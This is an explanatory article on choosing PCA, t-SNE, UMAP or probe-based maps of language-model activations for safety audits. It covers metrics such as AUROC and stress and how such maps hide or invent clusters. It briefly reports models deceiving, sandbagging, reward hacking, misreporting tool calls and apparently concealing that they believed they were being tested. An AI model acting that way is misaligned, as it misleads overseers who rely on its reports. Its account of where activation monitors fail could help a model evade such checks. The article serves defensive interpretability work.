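# Which geometric properties two-dimensional maps of model activations should preserve in safety audits

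## Activations, projections and what auditors look for in them

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are its activations. They can hold information that the written answer leaves out, so people who check models for dangerous behaviour have begun to inspect them. Because each activation has thousands of coordinates, auditors often use a map, which is a scatter plot where each dot stands for one activation. Making the map requires a projection, a rule that assigns a few coordinates, here usually two, to each activation. Every projection keeps some geometric relations and loses others, and which ones an auditor can do without depends on what the audit is trying to find out.

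### What an activation is and where to read it

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called the activation at that layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Even the smaller model produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers, for a 500-token answer, counting one activation per token at each layer.

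An activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and ordinary geometry applies. The distance between two activations is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Each activation also has a length, and any two have an angle between them, so two activations can point in almost the same direction and still be far apart because one is much longer.

Auditors can read activations at several points in each layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, describe the model as a set of components that all add their output to one running total, the residual stream. A layer contains an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. They record six vectors per layer: the normalised input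 to each component, the output of each component, and the residual stream after each addition. The choice of vectors affects the map because attention outputs and MLP outputs form clearly separate groups in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa. A plot that mixes them therefore shows two groups that reflect the type of component rather than honesty or any other property of the text.

An auditor also has to choose which token positions to use. The options include the last token of the prompt, the last token of the answer, and every token. The auditor can also average the activations over all tokens of a response, which gives one point per response and makes responses of different lengths comparable. However, averaging dilutes effects that appear at only a few tokens. If a lie occupies 10 tokens of a 500-token answer and shifts the activations only at those tokens, the average shifts by one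 fiftieth as much.

### What an audit tries to find

Safety auditors with access to a model's activations look for problems they could miss by reading only its answers. One is deception, where the model asserts something that its activations suggest it represents as false. Another is sandbagging, where the model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. Auditors also search for dangerous features. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, and a dangerous one might correspond to weapons knowledge or a plan to evade oversight. Auditors also look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies it.

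Behaviours that nobody listed beforehand are the hardest to look for. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found several. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into English text. It revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested and did not say so. The team also investigated misreported tool calls (requests to outside software) and an early version's habit of answering some English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In the transcripts they examined, the activations reflected the other language well before its first word appeared. An audit that sampled only the final token would not have shown when the switch began.

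As of late 2026, developers run safety audits themselves but have begun to admit outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals, according to the plan quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

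### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods and the easiest to interpret. Suppose an auditor has $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all from the same layer and reading place, each with $D = 4{,}096$ coordinates. Making the map takes four steps.

1. Compute the mean activation $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every $x_i$, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.
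2. Compute the covariance matrix, a $D \times D$ table whose entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together:

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top$$

3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along $v$. Sort the directions by $\lambda$, largest first. These are the principal components (PCs).
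4. Plot each activation at the coordinates $v_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$ and $v_2 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$.

Of all linear projections to two dimensions, principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the most variance and allows the most accurate reconstruction of the original points, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of the field, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the 4,096 coordinates, and an auditor can label it with its share of the variance, as in "PC1 (13%)". Only the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a mirror image of the map is equally correct. To work out what a component stands for in human terms, an auditor has to examine the responses at its two ends.

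The first two principal components can hold a small share of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to a language model's 768-dimensional vectors for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, and the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. PCA also doesn't use labels. If the topic of a response accounts for a variance of 100, its format for 40 and its honesty for 1, along three directions at right angles, the map shows topic and format but not honesty.

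Ning and colleagues skip the first step, centring the data, so that the origin stays in place. The leading component of uncentred data, however, often points roughly towards the mean, so it can reflect where the data lie more than how they differ.

### Neighbour embeddings

A neighbour embedding is designed to keep each point near its nearest neighbours, even if this distorts most other distances. The two popular versions are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection).

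t-SNE starts by turning distances in the full space into probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between activations $i$ and $j$. Seen from point $i$, every other point $j$ gets a weight $g_{ij}$ that shrinks with distance, and the affinity of $j$ to $i$ is its share of all the weights around $i$:

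$$g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2 / (2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad P_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} g_{ik}}$$

Take a point with three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and set $\sigma_i = 1$. The three weights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, and dividing by their sum gives affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Closeness therefore counts steeply. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets one number, the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the affinities around that point matches the logarithm of the perplexity. A point in a sparse region gets a wide $\sigma_i$ and a point in a crowded region a narrow one, so differences in density largely drop out. The algorithm then averages the two directions, with $n$ as the number of points:

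$$P_{ij} = \frac{P_{i|j} + P_{j|i}}{2n}$$

On the map, where point $i$ has the position $y_i$, a different formula defines the affinities. It falls off more slowly with distance, which leaves moderately distant points room to spread out:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points $y_i$ about, step by step, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

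$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This objective heavily penalises placing two true neighbours far apart, because $P_{ij}$ is large and $Q_{ij}$ is small. It penalises placing two distant points side by side only indirectly. Their own term is close to zero because $P_{ij}$ is, but the $Q_{ij}$ must sum to one, so any affinity given to false pairs is taken from true ones. The objective also has many local minima, so different starting layouts can produce different maps.

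UMAP first builds a graph that links each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the full space, weighting each link by distance, and then lays the graph out in two dimensions. Linked points attract each other and points in general repel each other until the layout settles. De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE in the same terms and trace the main difference to UMAP's stronger attraction. This makes UMAP's clusters look tighter, so their tightness is partly a product of the method.

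The axes of both maps correspond to no property of the activations. Only distances between points on the map enter the objective, so rotating the whole map by any angle gives an equally good solution. The distance between two clusters on the map also doesn't indicate how far apart they are in the full space. De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise removing tick marks and considering dropping labels such as "t-SNE 1". Standard t-SNE is also awkward to test on new responses because it gives positions only for the points it was given, whereas PCA gives a formula that applies to any new activation.

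### Linear probes and supervised projection

PCA and neighbour embeddings ignore labels. If the auditor already has responses with known labels, a supervised projection can use them to choose the axis. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A high score $s$ means "probably deceptive" and a low one "probably honest". The auditor typically finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ with logistic regression, which converts the score to a probability of deception, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and picks the values that make the known labels most probable. The boundary between the two predictions is flat, so it is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 4,096.

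Let $u$ be the probe direction $w$ scaled to length one. The auditor plots $u \cdot x$ on the horizontal axis, so horizontal position matches the probe's score up to a shift and a change of scale. The vertical axis can be anything. One sensible option is to subtract each activation's component along $u$ and plot the first principal component of what remains, which shows the largest variation that the probe does not use. Linear discriminant analysis, an older related method, picks the direction that best separates the class means relative to the spread within each class.

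A single axis makes sense if the model represents the concept along a single direction. This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, has considerable support, but Ning and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis and point to features that no single direction captures. Deception seems to be encoded along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments, and the best were more than 90% accurate. They then removed the directions they had found from the activations and looked for more. The number of directions that encoded deception ranged from 20 in a model with three billion parameters to nearly 100 in larger ones. A map along one probe direction is therefore only one of many views that would separate the classes.

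### Measuring a ranking with AUROC

A probe gives every response a score, and an auditor with limited time reads the highest scores first. The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Consider five responses:

| Response | True label | Probe score |
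|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 2.1 |
| B | honest | 0.9 |
| C | deceptive | 0.4 |
| D | honest | −0.3 |
| E | honest | −1.2 |

Pairing each of the two deceptive responses (A and C) with each of the three honest ones (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores above all three honest responses, and C scores above D and E but below B. The deceptive response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

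Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be reversed. Flipping the sign of every score in the table, for example, would give the same probe an AUROC of 1/6. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising A's score from 2.1 to 50 would not change it. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on a threshold, so an auditor can't use it to choose one. Flagging every score above zero here would catch both deceptive responses but also wrongly flag B.

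### How a map misleads

A map can show structure that the activations lack, or hide structure that they have. Bergam and colleagues call a clustered plot of unclustered data a false positive, and an unclustered plot of clustered data a false negative.

The way t-SNE computes affinities makes false positives easy to construct. In the earlier example, a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, whose squares are 1, 4 and 9. If we add 100 to each square, every weight shrinks by the same factor. That factor cancels in the division, so the affinities remain 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, even though the distances are now 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, which for most purposes are equal. In the same way, adding a constant to all the squared distances in a dataset leaves the t-SNE solutions unchanged, however weakly separated the clusters become. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there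 is an impostor dataset with the same t-SNE maps and arbitrarily weak separation. They also took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the distances very slightly, and obtained strikingly different maps depending on the change. An auditor who sees two separate clusters on a t-SNE map therefore cannot tell from the map whether the gap between them in the original data is wide or tiny.

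Probe directions can also produce false positives. With 200 labelled responses in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The resulting map shows a real gap between those 200 points, but the gap doesn't predict where new responses will fall. Auditors can detect this error by checking the map with held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe or the projection.

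PCA rarely shows a gap that isn't in the data, because an orthogonal projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Its usual fault is hiding real gaps between groups. In a PCA map of 3,450 human genomes by de Bodt and colleagues, one group overlapped others on the first two components and separated from them on the third. t-SNE can hide groups too. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two well-defined high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE displayed correctly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, that point is closer to the others than they are to one another, so it becomes a near neighbour of them all.

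In an audit, a false cluster is easier to correct than a hidden one. An auditor who sees a false cluster will read the responses in it and find that they have nothing in common, but a hidden cluster gives the auditor no reason to look further. If honest and deceptive responses differ along a direction that holds a thousandth of the variance, a PCA map will probably show them as a single cloud. An auditor who takes that cloud as evidence of honesty may clear a model that a probe would have flagged.

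## What two dimensions lose, and which property each audit question needs

A two-dimensional map can't always preserve the distances between even four points. Suppose four activations are all at distance 1 from one another. In three dimensions they form a regular tetrahedron, but four points in a plane can't all be equally far apart. A square comes closest, with diagonals √2, or about 1.41, times as long as its sides. The ratio of the longest distance to the shortest can't be smaller because any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two. In the square arrangement, two of the six pairs therefore look about 41% farther apart than the rest, although all six distances between the activations are equal.

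Flat maps distort larger sets more. If 10,000 points are all equally far apart, every flat map of them makes some pair look at least 99 times as distant as some other pair. This is because points kept at least one unit apart take up area, and a region with enough area for 10,000 of them is about 100 units across. Real activations are never exactly equidistant, but the distances between them tend to be similar because each distance adds up thousands of small coordinate differences.

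### How many dimensions distances need

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. For any $n$ points, there is a linear map to $k$ dimensions that changes every squared distance by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, as long as

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

Dasgupta and Gupta proved this form in 2003 by showing that a random projection works with positive probability. For 10,000 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lemma requires about 7,900 dimensions. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in squared distances, so the distances themselves stay within about 5%. An auditor who accepts a 10% error in the distances can raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.19, which lowers the requirement to about 2,300 dimensions. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have only 4,096 coordinates, so a projection to 7,900 dimensions would not reduce them.

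No algorithm can bring the number of dimensions down to two for every set of activations. Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that some sets of $n$ points need at least a constant times $\ln n / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions to preserve all pairwise distances within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, even with a nonlinear map. This lower bound matches the upper bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma up to a constant factor. It applies to the worst case, so activations that happened to lie in a plane would still need only two dimensions.

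### How many dimensions neighbours need

Neighbour embeddings aim only to keep neighbours together. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked whether even that much fits into a few dimensions. They start from a graph that has one node per data point and a link between each pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph at level $\alpha$ if there is a radius $r$ such that

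- linked points lie less than $r$ apart on the map, and
- unlinked points lie at least $\alpha r$ apart.

With $\alpha = 1$, a reader can recover any point's neighbours by drawing a circle of radius $r$ around it. A lower $\alpha$ allows some non-neighbours inside the circle, and a higher one requires a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. The map may otherwise distort the distances between non-neighbours arbitrarily.

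Suppose, for example, that a response has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. With $\alpha = 1$, all six must lie inside the circle around that response and at least $r$ from each other. Only five fit, because two points inside the circle can be $r$ apart only if the angle between them, seen from the centre, exceeds 60 degrees. The previous section's example, in which one added point kept t-SNE from showing two clusters, is an extreme case of this problem.

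Snoeck and colleagues turn this packing argument into a general bound. For all but a vanishing fraction of graphs on $n$ points, the dimension of the map must be at least

$$\frac{\ln n - 2 \ln 2}{2 \ln (8/\alpha)}$$

so it grows with $\log n$. This holds for every kind of metric space, and the dimension in question is the doubling dimension: the smallest $d$ such that $2^d$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For the plane it is 3. The bound describes growth, and its actual values are small. With $\alpha = 1$ it comes to 1.9 for 10,000 points, and it rules out the plane only above about a million points.

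Maps on paper or a screen use Euclidean distance, where the result for $\alpha = 1$ is far stronger. Nearly all graphs need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, which means more than two dimensions for 34 points and at least 667 for 10,000.

"Nearly all graphs" is a weaker claim than it seems, because in a typical graph in these theorems a coin toss decides each link. With 10,000 points, each point then has about 5,000 neighbours, whereas auditors usually work with a few dozen at most. In real data, two neighbours of the same activation are also often neighbours of each other, which makes the graph easier to draw. Snoeck and colleagues also treat random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows almost as fast as $\log n$, but for 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each, the explicit bound is only about 1.6. In Euclidean space, the $n/15$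 barrier does not apply to such graphs, and a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$ is enough.

Clustered data can still need more dimensions as the dataset grows. In another set of random graphs, Snoeck and colleagues linked two points with probability $p$ if they were in the same cluster and with a lower probability $q$ if they were in different clusters. The bound then combines the logarithm of the number of points, with weight $1 - p + q - pq$, and the logarithm of the number of clusters. For very distinct clusters, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, that weight is 0.11, so the required dimension still grows with the number of points, though slowly. The growth stops if all members of a cluster are neighbours ($p = 1$), but it returns if the map must also leave a gap between neighbours and non-neighbours.

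These results are compatible with the evidence that t-SNE can display well-separated clusters, because a map can keep clusters apart and still scramble the neighbours inside each one. Activations may lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, and the results do not settle this case, which is the most relevant to auditors. Snoeck and colleagues name such data as a subject for further work, along with the question of what share of neighbourhoods a flat map can keep. The theorems give auditors a reason to expect losses, but the size of the loss has to be measured on each map.

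Those measurements differ by property. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 133 papers on unreliable maps and concluded that every method distorts the data and that a quality measure has to suit the task. Below, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between activations $i$ and $j$ in the full space, and $e_{ij}$ is their distance on the map.

### Variance explained

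The share of variance that a PCA map keeps follows from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix:

$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D}$$

A map that explains a high share of the variance reconstructs the original points accurately on average, but it can still omit what the auditor is looking for. In the earlier example of topic, format and honesty, the two components explain 99.3% of the variance but leave out honesty.

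A high share of explained variance doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the visible pattern either. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) re-examined a well-known illustration of PCA, based on nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from the early mammal *Kuehneotherium*. The first two components explained 95.5% of the variance in the original analysis by Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), and 93.7% in Marchetti's calculation. The map has a fairly compact group in its lower half and a looser one above. Jolliffe and Cadima took the compact group for a species of *Kuehneotherium* and the looser one for a related animal.

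Marchetti looked for these clusters in the nine-dimensional data and did not find them. In one check, Marchetti plotted each tooth as a curve computed from its nine measurements. Clusters would have appeared as bands of similar curves, but there were none. t-SNE arranged the teeth in a ring, and persistent homology, which detects loops in data, also found a loop.

The ring is the weaker part of the evidence. t-SNE produced it with cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, but not with ordinary distance. If centred data lie almost in a plane and surround their mean, they fall close to a circle once length is ignored, whatever shape they had before. Marchetti also suspects that the ring comes mainly from the constraints of the measurements and attaches no biological meaning to it. But the doubt about the two species doesn't depend on the ring. The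 map kept about 95% of the variance, and that wasn't enough to establish whether the group in its lower half was a real cluster.

### Distances and the size of the map

The usual measure of how well a map keeps distances is normalised stress, where the sums run over all pairs of points:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_{ij} - e_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

A perfect map has a stress of 0. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods that place points on the map so that the distances between them stay as close as possible to the originals. The best-known versions do this by minimising stress.

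Normalised stress has a serious defect because it depends on the size of the map, which carries no meaning and varies greatly between programs. If the auditor draws the four equidistant points from the start of this section as a square with sides of length 1, the stress is 0.24. Drawing the same square ten times larger raises the stress to 10.6. Putting all four points on a single spot gives a stress of exactly 1, so by this measure a map with no information is ten times better than the enlarged square.

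Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, tested how much the size of a map affects its normalized stress on two dozen datasets. MDS should nearly always have the lowest stress, because it is the only method in the comparison that optimises stress directly. At the default sizes, PCA had lower stress than MDS in 4% of trials. When they enlarged all the maps tenfold, PCA beat MDS in 83% of trials, and a random scatter of points beat it in nearly 80%. On one small dataset, they could produce any ranking of MDS, t-SNE and a random layout by changing the sizes of the maps.

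Their remedy is to try every size and keep the lowest stress. If $c$ is the factor by which the auditor resizes the map, the best value and the resulting stress are

$$c = \frac{\sum d_{ij}\, e_{ij}}{\sum e_{ij}^2}, \qquad S_{\min} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\left(\sum d_{ij}\, e_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2 \, \sum e_{ij}^2}}$$

For the square, this scale-normalised stress is 0.17 whatever its size. (The formula for $c$ printed in the paper has $\sum d_{ij}^2$ in the denominator, which does not give the minimum.) With scale-normalised stress, the random scatter never beat MDS, and t-SNE beat it in 0.4% of trials. Smelser and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which t-SNE minimises, also changes with the map's scale, so it is not a fair way to compare t-SNE maps with maps from other methods.

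### The ranking of distances

Some audit questions depend only on the order of the distances, such as whether sandbagged answers lie nearer to refusals or to honest mistakes. A Shepard diagram shows how well a map keeps this order. It plots one dot for each pair of activations, with the distance in the full space on the horizontal axis and the distance on the map on the vertical axis. If the map keeps the order, the dots rise steadily from left to right.

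Spearman's rank correlation condenses the diagram into one number. The auditor ranks all $m$ pairs by $d_{ij}$, ranks them again by $e_{ij}$, and takes the difference $\delta$ between the two ranks of each pair. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum \delta^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Enlarging the map changes no ranks, so this measure avoids the scale problem. On a dataset of 178 wines, an MDS map by Smelser and colleagues scored 0.36 and a random layout scored 0.001. There are about 50 million pairs for 10,000 activations, but a random sample of pairs gives a good estimate.

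The order of distances is a ranking of pairs of responses, while the AUROC from the previous section measures a ranking of single responses by suspicion. A map can preserve one ranking and lose the other. For example, if deception lies along a direction with little variance, a PCA map may keep nearly all distances in order, yet a suspicion ranking based on that map may be no better than chance.

### Neighbourhoods

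A map can go wrong about neighbours by adding false ones or by losing true ones. Trustworthiness measures the damage from false neighbours. For each point $i$, let $U_i$ be the set of points that are among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the full space, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the full space, where the nearest has rank 1. Then

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_i} (r_{ij} - k)$$

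Each false neighbour counts more the farther away it is in the full space. The factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 when $k$ is less than half of $n$. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged. It sums over the points that are among the $k$ nearest in the full space but not on the map, weighting each by how far its rank on the map exceeds $k$.

A map can have a high trustworthiness score even when many of the neighbours it shows are badly wrong. Suppose that each of 1,000 activations has 10 neighbours on the map, and that nine are correct but the tenth is only its 500th nearest in the original activation space. The trustworthiness is still 0.95.

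Smelser and colleagues compare trustworthiness and continuity to precision and recall. A map that lays two distant groups on top of each other keeps most true neighbours fairly close but adds many false ones, so trustworthiness falls more than continuity. Continuity falls more when a map splits one group in half. An auditor who reads the responses around a flagged one will waste time on false neighbours if trustworthiness is low, and will miss similar responses that the map has placed elsewhere if continuity is low. Missing similar responses is usually the worse mistake in a safety audit.

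### Cluster separation and linear separability

The silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are. For an activation $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of a dataset is the mean over all its points. A point at a mean distance of 2 from its own cluster and 5 from the next has a silhouette of 0.6. Values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap or touch, and negative values mean that points lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

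Linear separability is a weaker requirement. Deceptive and honest responses are linearly separable if some weights $w$ and offset $b$ make $w \cdot x + b$ positive for the activation vector $x$ of every deceptive response and negative for that of every honest one. This condition rarely holds exactly on new examples, so the practical measure is a linear probe's AUROC or accuracy on held-out data.

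In thousands of dimensions the two measures can disagree almost completely. Suppose honest and deceptive responses form two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. Two responses are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 4{,}096} \approx 90.5$ apart if they come from the same cloud and $\sqrt{8{,}192 + 100} \approx 91.1$ apart if they come from different clouds. The silhouette score is about 0.006, which most analysts would read as no clusters. But a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about one response in 3.5 million, because a response would have to be five standard deviations from its cloud's centre in one particular direction to cross it.

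If the auditor projects the clouds onto the line through their centres and one other direction, the silhouette score rises to about 0.8. The separation on that map is real, and the projection removed 4,094 directions of noise that hid it. So a low silhouette score in the full space is not evidence that a model represents honest and deceptive responses similarly.

To measure how much separability a map keeps, the auditor can train the same kind of classifier on the two map coordinates and compare its held-out AUROC with that of the probe in the full space. If the map is linear, with $y = Vx$ for a matrix $V$ with two rows, then $w \cdot y = (V^\top w) \cdot x$, so every straight line on the map corresponds to a flat boundary in the full space. When a line separates two classes on a PCA map, a hyperplane therefore separates the same points among the original activations. However, classes that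 a hyperplane separates in the full space can still overlap on the map. With t-SNE and UMAP, linear separation on the map doesn't guarantee linear separation in the full space, or the reverse, because a straight line on these maps corresponds to no flat boundary in the full space.

### Density and outlyingness

Density describes how tightly activations crowd together. In an audit, a dense group might consist of near-identical stock refusals, and a sparse one of answers that vary a great deal. A simple measure is the local radius, the mean distance from an activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours, whose set is $N_k(i)$:

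$$R_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} d_{ij}$$

A small local radius means high density. The auditor computes each point's local radius in the full space and on the map, then correlates the logarithms of the two. A correlation near 1 means crowded regions still look crowded. t-SNE does badly on this measure because its adaptive widths $\sigma_i$ even out density. The UMAP variant densMAP adds a term to the objective that rewards preserving the local radii.

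Outlyingness is the distance of a single activation from the bulk of the data. One measure is simply the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the mean $\bar{x}$ and the covariance matrix $C$ to count in standard deviations, allowing for the spread of the data in each direction:

$$M_i = \sqrt{(x_i - \bar{x})^\top C^{-1} (x_i - \bar{x})}$$

The inverse $C^{-1}$ exists only if there are more activations than coordinates. With 500 responses and 4,096 coordinates, the auditor first has to reduce the data to a few dozen principal components or add a small constant to the diagonal of $C$. To check a map, the auditor can list the 20 most outlying activations in the full space and the 20 most outlying on the map, then count how many appear in both.

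Both common types of map, PCA and t-SNE, can fail this check. A PCA map shows only the first two principal components, so a response ten standard deviations out along the fiftieth may land in the middle. In t-SNE, the affinities around each point add up to 1 even if the point is isolated, so a remote activation is drawn towards its nearest neighbours about as strongly as any other activation is towards its own. A t-SNE map therefore doesn't reliably show how extreme an outlier is.

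### How analysts choose a method in practice

Analysts often use a method that does not keep the property they need. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive charts for exploring data. They found seven tasks for which analysts use such maps:

| Task | What the analyst judges from the map | Better suited |
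|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points resemble a given one | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no group | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups exist | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different two points are | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability | How distinct labelled classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster distance | How different two groups are | PCA, MDS |
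| Cluster density | How varied the members of a group are | PCA, MDS |

The last column reflects earlier benchmarks, user studies and case studies. Jeon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the methods treat distance. t-SNE and UMAP mostly distinguish neighbours from non-neighbours, which is enough to find a group. PCA and MDS treat distance as a continuous quantity, which an analyst needs in order to compare amounts.

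t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers and UMAP in 31, and analysts used both for suitable and unsuitable tasks alike. t-SNE accounted for the largest number of misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse relative to its use. The rate for PCA and MDS was around 50%, so unsuitable choices were common with every major method. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method.

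Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to make the map easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. This habit would be dangerous in a safety audit, because an auditor who adjusts the settings until honest and deceptive responses form two separate clusters learns little about the model from that separation.

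Jeon and colleagues judged suitability by the method alone because nearly all the studies they examined omitted the settings. This limits their review, since settings such as perplexity can change what a map keeps. Habits also differ between fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Neither study included safety audits.

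Two of the seven recommendations also need changing for auditors. PCA and MDS show class separability more faithfully than t-SNE and UMAP, which tend to exaggerate the gap between classes. But all four methods ignore labels, so an auditor who has labels should use a probe. The recommendation on outliers is based largely on a user study of how well people pick them out on a map, which is a reasonable test for finding points that stand apart from visible clusters. An auditor who needs to know how extreme a response is, or who must not overlook one, should compute its outlyingness in the full space and use the map only for display.

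### Matching audit questions to properties

The table below extends the seven tasks to the questions that come up in a safety audit. No single map preserves all these properties, so an audit covering several of the questions usually needs several maps.

| Audit question | Property the map must keep | Measure | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can honest and deceptive responses be told apart? | Linear separability | Held-out AUROC or accuracy, in the full space and on the map | Probe direction on one axis, largest remaining component on the other |
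| Which responses should a person read first? | Order of the responses along one axis | AUROC on new data | Probe score as an axis |
| Which responses are unusual, and how unusual? | Outlyingness | Mahalanobis distance or distance to the $k$-th neighbour; overlap between the top 20 in the full space and on the map | Scores from the full space, shown as colours on any map |
| Which responses resemble a flagged one? | Neighbourhoods | Trustworthiness and continuity | List of nearest neighbours from the full space; t-SNE or UMAP for an overview |
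| Are there groups that nobody has labelled? | Neighbourhoods and cluster separation | Trustworthiness and continuity; silhouette in the full space and on the map | t-SNE or UMAP, followed by a check of each group in the full space |
| How far apart are two groups? | Distances | Scale-normalised stress | MDS or PCA |
| Is one group nearer to a second or to a third? | Ranking of distances | Spearman correlation, Shepard diagram | MDS or PCA |
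| Is one kind of response more varied than another? | Density | Correlation of the logarithms of the local radii | PCA, MDS or densMAP |
| What do the activations vary by most? | Variance | Share of variance explained | PCA |

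## Preparing activations so that the map does not show vector length or formatting

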